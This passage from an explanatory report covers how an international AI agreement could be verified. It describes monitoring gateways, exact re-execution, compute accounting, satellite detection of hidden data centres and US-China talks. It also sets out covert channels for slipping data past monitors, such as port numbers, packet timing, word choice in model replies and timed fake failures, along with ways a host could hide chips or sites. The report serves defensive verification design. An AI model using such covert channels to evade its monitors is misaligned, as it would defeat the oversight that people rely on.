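Cankaya instead proposes that each side bring its own electronics, arranged so that neither side can use its device to cheat without the other noticing. The two sides share only simple components, most importantly passive fibre splitters. Data centres send much of their data as light through glass fibres. The simplest splitter consists of two fibres with their glass cores fused together, so that some of the light goes each way. It contains no processor or software that could hold a backdoor. Either side can inspect it under a microscope, or demand to replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

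Before a reply from N to a customer leaves the monitored cluster, a gateway device called an active warden removes places to hide a message. For instance, each packet of data carries a port number, which helps direct it to the right program. A sender who can choose between two port numbers can convey one bit with each choice. At a thousand connections a second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. The warden replaces such numbers with random ones.

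The two sides generate those random numbers jointly, because either side could hide messages in numbers it controlled. They could use the same method to pick records for checking. The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too. Both sides can watch the warden's output through splitters.

A processor that the inspector trusts then hashes the traffic and sends the hashes out of the building. The host distrusts this processor because it handles customers' conversations in readable form, so a splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the host a copy of everything the processor sends. The host computes the same hashes from its own records and compares them with that copy. If the processor sent out part of a conversation, the host would see data that matched none of its hashes.

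The processor could still signal to the inspector through tiny changes in the timing or the light. To prevent this, the host's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again as fresh light on its own schedule. The host could change the hashes during this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspector's processor, which checks that the hashes match the ones it sent.

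Each hash also has to cover many tokens, because the inspector could identify a single token by hashing all 200,000 or so possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised machine could guess a plausible sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. Hashing a hundred packets together makes such guessing infeasible.

### Three computers that must agree

The sealed facility that reruns N's work needs larger computers, which are harder to secure. The *System overview* draft calls for at least three, from different suppliers and running different software. The host trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and an outside party trusts a third. All of them receive the same records, and nothing leaves the facility unless their results match.

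If the host's computer falsely passes a forbidden reply, the inspector's computer gives a different result. If the inspector's computer outputs part of N's weights, the other two computers' outputs won't match, so the message stays inside. Two computers would be enough to detect either problem, but a third makes an attack harder and might help investigators work out which of the other two was at fault.

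Each side would still need powerful AI chips to run N, and might not trust even the ones it had bought. The draft would give each side a small, simple computer to manage an untrusted AI chip. The small computer sends the chip the request and N's weights but withholds the answer that the host claims N gave, so that a compromised chip cannot simply repeat it. The chip runs N and returns the result, which the small computer compares with the claimed answer.

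Two computers that are working properly and haven't been tampered with can produce exactly the same result, unlike two neutron detectors, so any difference is a reason to investigate. An inspector can also test a hashing device with any data, whereas testing nuclear equipment may require several kilograms of plutonium. Such tests would catch faults and crude tampering, but not a backdoor that activates only on a secret signal.

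Exact agreement depends on solving the rounding problem. Cankaya argues that the host only has to record the order in which the chip added its numbers, or the settings that determine that order, including how many requests the chip handled together. Software on another kind of computer can then reproduce the original calculation exactly. He has demonstrated this for a four-billion-parameter model, using software he had not optimised for speed.

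A reader of the draft objected that exact repetition would require companies to freeze or constantly recheck their entire software. Cankaya replied that many systems for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions, and the reader accepted this. But the reader doubted that inspectors could recheck a sample of training with modest resources, because each step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya suggests starting with models in use and relying on tests of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

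### What could still leak

Even a perfect gateway has to let N's replies through. Using Rinberg and colleagues' results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the choice of words in those replies could hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Rinberg and colleagues calculated 200 days, but they assumed only about a terabyte of traffic a day. Exact re-execution would block most of this leakage, so the design needs it to protect the model as well as to avoid disputes.

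The host could also fake breakdowns. A cluster of that size should have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. By choosing when each one cuts off a reply, the host could send roughly a kilobit a day. That is too little to steal a model but could carry the result of a short secret calculation. The inspector would need another way to detect the calculation, such as comparing the declared work with the chips' capacity.

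Leaks towards the inspector are more serious. The computers in the sealed facility handle weights and customers' data, and the draft warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. The inspector's computer could send one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, because the missing result would itself be a signal. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. The facility might be as small as three server racks, so guards could at least watch it much more closely than a whole data centre.

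A hostile state could build a replica of the system and practise attacking it in secret. Cankaya responds that a host that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid detection every time, and that an attack would have to get past several layers of checks at once. This is a good reason to expect the checks to deter attacks, if an alarm has consequences.

However, the draft says only that a disagreement between the computers triggers an investigation, and treats the investigation itself as out of scope. It also does not explain how one side's device could raise an alarm over a channel secure enough to withstand a hostile state. A reader suggested that a cheat could hide among routine false alarms, which the inspector would learn to ignore. The Tachonian and Avalonian teams faced a similar difficulty, since a host will want a say in any procedure that could lead to it being wrongly accused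 of cheating.

### Cost, and what exists

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Hashing shouldn't be expensive, since they calculate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using 13% of its logic.

Storage would cost more. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the host would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, the drives would cost €22.5 million, estimated at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. If the inspector kept a hash for every token, the hashes would fill another 200 petabytes, adding about €3.6 million. These figures assume that the data is packaged very wastefully, and grouping or compressing it could reduce them by a factor of a hundred or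 more. But they cover only the drives, not servers, backup copies or electricity.

No comparable estimate exists for the whole system, with its sealed facility, guards and shielding. The *System overview* draft says the system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to install. These figures are design targets, not results from building the system.

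| Part of the system | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying traffic from cables | Commercial equipment; Frankfurt's stock exchange has used 60 such devices | Tests of passive splitters on the fastest links inside AI data centres |
| Active warden | A research version built on a programmable network switch | A version fixed in simple hardware |
| Gateway that both sides check | A design, and a software simulation running at about 39 megabits a second | A hardware demonstration |
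| Sealed facility with three computers | A design, and prototypes of related ideas | A complete facility |
| Exact re-execution | A demonstration on a small model | Efficient software for large models, and a method for training |
| Blocking radio and power-line signals | Specialist shielding and filters | Versions that factories can make quickly and in large numbers |

The simulation ran about 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link, but other engineers have built wardens that keep up with such a link. So working versions of most of the parts exist. Nobody has shown that the parts can withstand a hostile state when combined, and nuclear researchers also had working parts long before they had anything that rivals would accept.

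The first hardware demonstration could be small. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using one server to stand in for the host's cluster, one gateway, and one server to do the checking. Engineers from two rival countries could build it together, with each team trying to make the other's device leak or give a false result. They could also rehearse a false alarm, which would test whether both teams still trusted the equipment afterwards.

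## If the model cannot be inspected like a warhead, can the chips that run it be?

A copy of M can sit unnoticed on any drive, but it needs chips to run, and training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. These chips can't be copied over a network, and few factories can make them. Many researchers therefore want inspectors to track chips instead of models. The nuclear precedent is the inspection of civil plants, where the IAEA accounts for plutonium and uranium without having to examine a weapon.

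### Accounting for plutonium and for chips

The IAEA accounts for nuclear material by checking that each plant's opening stock, plus whatever arrived and minus whatever left, equals its closing stock. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, so inspectors need to notice a gap of that size.

Researchers call the AI version compute accounting. The host declares its AI chips, giving the type, serial number and site of each. The inspector compares this list with the manufacturers' production and sales records, which should reveal whether the host left out a large batch of chips.

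The inspector then visits the sites at short notice, so that the host can't move chips between buildings to have them counted twice. As with N's replies, a random sample is enough. If 1% of a site's 100,000 declared chips are missing, checking 300 serial numbers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

The next step is to show that permitted work accounts for the chips' computing capacity. An H100, which researchers often use as a unit of computing power, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Real jobs achieve perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data. Over 30 days, 100,000 H100s would therefore perform about 10²⁶ FLOP. If the host's declared jobs add up to 10²⁶ FLOP, and re-execution of a random sample confirms the declarations, the chips had little capacity left for undeclared work. If the jobs add up to only 6 × 10²⁵, the host has to explain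 the missing 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This calculation depends heavily on the 40% utilisation figure. If the inspector knows only that utilisation was between 35% and 45%, the uncertainty at this site over a month is 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the host could hide a training run of that size within the inspector's margin of error. Nuclear accountants face the same problem at large plants. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten weapons.

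A host could also exaggerate how much computing a permitted job needed and use the excess for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore want researchers to work out how to calculate the best utilisation a job could achieve on a given cluster, so that an inspector can recognise a suspiciously wasteful job.

All of this covers only the data centres that the inspector knows about. The last and hardest step is to establish that the host has no others, and this depends partly on how difficult it is to obtain chips in secret.

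### How far chips resemble fissile material

Advanced chips are very hard to make, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) traces their supply chain to a handful of companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make the fast memory, and only one, the Dutch company ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An inspector could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If that failed, the parties could stop production, because advanced chips come from only a few factories, whereas uranium is mined in many countries.

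If inspectors controlled new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Any chips the host had hidden would wear out and become slow compared with newer ones. A hidden stock of chips is therefore more like the tritium in a warhead than the plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years.

The resemblance is weaker once the chips are in use. Fuel for most nuclear power stations contains no more than about 5% uranium-235, while a weapon usually needs around 90%. To turn fuel into weapons material, a state would have to put it through an enrichment plant, which takes time and which inspectors can watch. Chips have no equivalent of enrichment. The same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon without any change to its serial number or location.

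A sealed, unpowered chip would be as easy to verify as plutonium sealed in storage, but it would be useless to its owner. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching the chips off as a last resort if monitoring leaves too much doubt. A shutdown would work at declared sites, but a host would agree to it only if it valued the agreement more than the work the chips were permitted to do.

The other important difference is how much of the material is dangerous. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, and the IAEA has used its figure of eight kilograms for decades. But the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling as training methods improve.

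### Would preparation make the problem manageable?

Baker's 2023 report makes the fullest case that chips could play the role in an AI treaty that nuclear material plays in the non-proliferation treaties. He asks whether each objection that states would probably raise was overcome in the nuclear case. He counts an objection as overcome if states faced a similar or greater difficulty with some nuclear verification system, adopted the system anyway, and found that it worked.

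The first objection to inspecting chips is that it would compromise secrecy. Hosts would have to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed their nuclear weapon bases. Inspectors would also get close to valuable data and software. Baker argues that states have accepted this kind of risk before, and that they could do so again if engineers first develop ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them.

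His rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as inspecting nuclear plants, or less. That holds only if the rules are limited to very large training runs and if ordinary chips, such as those in gaming computers, cannot be used to get round them. Engineers would also have to keep down the cost of building verification into AI chips.

A lack of precedents could also delay a system, so Baker recommends starting with a weak one that states can quickly strengthen. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones.

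The argument shows that each of these difficulties has a precedent, but not that states would accept all of them together for the sake of AI. Baker acknowledges that AI security was a fairly low priority for governments when he wrote, which made them less likely to put up with expensive inspections.

His technical plan has also dated, because it relied on mechanisms built into the chips, with the delays and problems of trust described in the previous section. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, are more hopeful about separate devices on the network cables, which might need as little as several months of concentrated work. Baker's own later report with colleagues includes both among its six layers of verification:

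| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | An estimate of total computing, to compare with the declared total | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
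| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the host's help | Other states cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues believe that a full version of any one of these largely independent layers could verify compliance. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner than the technical ones.

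Layers of verification are more likely to catch a violation between them if they fail independently. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it is 87.5%. But network taps and power meters only cover the buildings where they are installed, so at a secret data centre the inspector would be relying mainly on chip records, staff and spies. If the host had chosen a small and loyal team to run the place, whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably fail together.

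### What the Oxford report assumes

Harack and colleagues are more specific than Baker. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that states could after about five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify then, because the devices move around and armed forces would resist close inspection.

They try to make this conclusion robust by assuming the worst. They assume that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve, that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work.

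Their scheme works much like the sealed facility described earlier, but uses a neutral data centre that both sides have checked. One version depends on the secure enclaves in today's AI chips, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on those against a determined United States or China. The other version uses the network devices, which still need research. The report also suggests that armed forces could keep monitored data centres in containers and move them to undisclosed places, which would keep their locations secret while monitoring continued.

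This seems a plausible answer to the last two assumptions, which are about secrecy. The first two cause a different problem. If a host can train a powerful model on a few small sites, the inspector must be sure there are no undeclared small sites, and the neutral data centre can't help with that. Harack and colleagues expect satellites, intelligence agencies and other one-sided methods to limit how much a host can leave out of its declaration, but how well those methods work depends on the size of what the host is hiding.

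### How large a data centre could a host hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: controlling what monitored chips do, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that have escaped monitoring. They compared eight published proposals and found that most of the detail concerned the first task. They think an agreement would fail first at the third.

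The estimate of what inspectors could find rests mostly on cooling. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building covers only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings with less than 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small would stand out in a satellite image.

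A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on almost half of American commercial buildings. A program that searched satellite images for data centres found all those in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that.

Electricity records likewise become less useful for finding smaller data centres. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, so an inspector could investigate each one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, but so do many ordinary businesses.

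Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If the host does try, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. A host might, for example, put the chips in a factory that already used a lot of power and cooling water.

Sales records also put a rough limit on the size of any hidden cluster. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips is a very high limit, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each. Most of those chips are probably in ordinary use by companies that have had no reason to announce it.

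The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each government enforces the rules honestly at home. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other, where a host would have a whole state's resources for concealment.

### What could a host do with a hidden site?

At 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. With the training methods available in 2026, it would produce a considerably better model than GPT-4, so a site near the limit of what satellites can find is large enough for serious AI development.

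Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would forbid training runs above a compute limit. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit, on the same assumptions about speed and utilisation.

| Limit on a training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
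| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

Detection would work fairly well for enforcing a limit of 10²⁷. A host would need a very large hidden site to break that limit within a year, and a site of that size would be difficult to conceal. With a limit of 10²⁴, a host could cheat in a month with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building.

If Harack and colleagues are right to expect efficient training across many sites, the host could also replace one building of 10,000 chips with ten of 1,000, each too small for satellites to detect reliably. But the sites would have to exchange data, and more people would have to know about them, which would create other risks of exposure.

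Retiring M is harder to verify than a limit on training, because M can run on so few chips. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold M, so a hidden site with 10,000 could run about 600 copies at once.

### Why a fixed limit loses its meaning

A compute limit is useful because training compute roughly predicts what a model can do. But a better harness or a little fine-tuning can unlock abilities with hardly any extra training compute, and the relationship changes as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

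Suppose two states agree to limit training to 10²⁶ FLOP because they worry about models trained with more. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, training a model with the same abilities t years later takes 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years. A host could then train the kind of model the states meant to prevent and stay well within the limit.

They could lower the limit every year to keep up, but violations would become harder to find. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips, which a satellite should be able to detect if the host has not hidden them. If efficiency triples each year, the same model would take about 9,600 chips after one year, just below the size that can be detected reliably, and about 1,100 after three. If efficiency only doubles each year, it would take about 3,600 chips after three years, which is still too few to detect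 reliably.

Better hardware has a similar effect. Data centres are detected by their heat, so the limit of detection is about 10 megawatts, not 10,000 chips. If a new generation of chips did twice as much work for the same power, a building could hold twice as much compute without being detected. Consumer graphics chips are another gap. Harack and colleagues consider the best of them nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement would have to track them too or restrict what they can do.

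A lower limit would also bring more organizations under inspection. The rules might affect only a few large companies at 10²⁶ FLOP, but at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP they would cover many more firms and perhaps some universities, each with its own secrets to protect.

How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement is for. If both states may keep developing AI under safety rules, a hidden site with a hundredth of the host's declared compute would probably produce a model well behind those in open use, and defenders would have better models to work with. The inspector could accept some uncertainty. If the states have agreed to stop at a certain level, a small hidden site could produce the most capable model in the world. Compute accounting is much better suited to the first kind of agreement, even though the second would need verification more.

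### Could an agreement slow the research itself?

Because better methods erode the limit, some researchers want an agreement to restrict work on them. This would be hard to verify by counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of these methods. About half also took less than around 10²¹ FLOP of total computation, which eight H100s could perform in under four days. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size worldwide.

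Many ideas that work on a few chips fail on a large cluster, so the host would need larger tests to learn which of its secret ideas were worth using. Larger tests would be easier to detect, so an inspector might still have a chance to catch the host before it used an idea, although that chance would shrink as large tests became cheaper.

Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and supports an international halt to the most advanced AI development, focuses on people and records rather than chips. He lists 28 possible measures but does not decide which research an agreement should ban. Eight of the measures, including whistleblower rewards, interviews, search warrants and sting operations, are aimed at secret projects. He offers as a model an American programme that pays whistleblowers who report financial crime 10–30% of the money collected. It has paid out more than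 $2 billion since 2010.

Twelve more measures apply to laboratories that have declared themselves. Inspectors could work there permanently, as they have at every American nuclear power station since 1978. An AI system could read a laboratory's code and report only whether it contained forbidden research. This would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need to be sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had deceived it. Inspectors could also test new models for gains in ability that the declared research did not explain. The other measures would monitor declared chips or keep dangerous methods and models from spreading. Scher says that some of the 28 measures are not ready to use and that others may prove undesirable.

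The number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to progress at the frontier, and thinks a ban backed by criminal law would discourage most of them. He guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls this speculative. The guess also fits companies and academics better than a secret government project, whose researchers would be breaking the agreement on their government's orders.

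If AI systems come to do most of the research, watching people will achieve less, because copies of a model don't change jobs, attend conferences or report their employer. Scher points out that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people. But inspectors can monitor only the copies they know about.

### What have the United States and China discussed?

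Any chip-based agreement would need at least China and the United States. In September 2026, they held their first official exchange on AI within the current trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed later that month on the dialogue and incident channel mentioned earlier, with the next round due in November.

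Outside experts expected little more than that. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Such a system would give both governments practice in collecting and exchanging sensitive company reports, though it would not verify anything. This is close to the limited start Baker recommends.

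Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work on ways to warn each other about safety problems and share methods of testing advanced models. The emergency channel was not yet operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. It would also be among the hardest promises to verify, because it concerns how armed forces use AI in secret.

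None of these accounts, the latest from 24 November, mentions verification, inspections or declarations of chips. Researchers have gone further than the governments. That day, the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on what the two countries could and could not verify together.

The United States and China are in open conflict over chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

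These restrictions would make compute accounting harder to negotiate. A full Chinese declaration would show Washington how many restricted chips had reached China despite the rules, and might help it close the remaining routes. If China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, the records of TSMC and its suppliers will cover a smaller share of the world's supply. Inspectors would then need access to Chinese chip factories as well as Chinese data centres.
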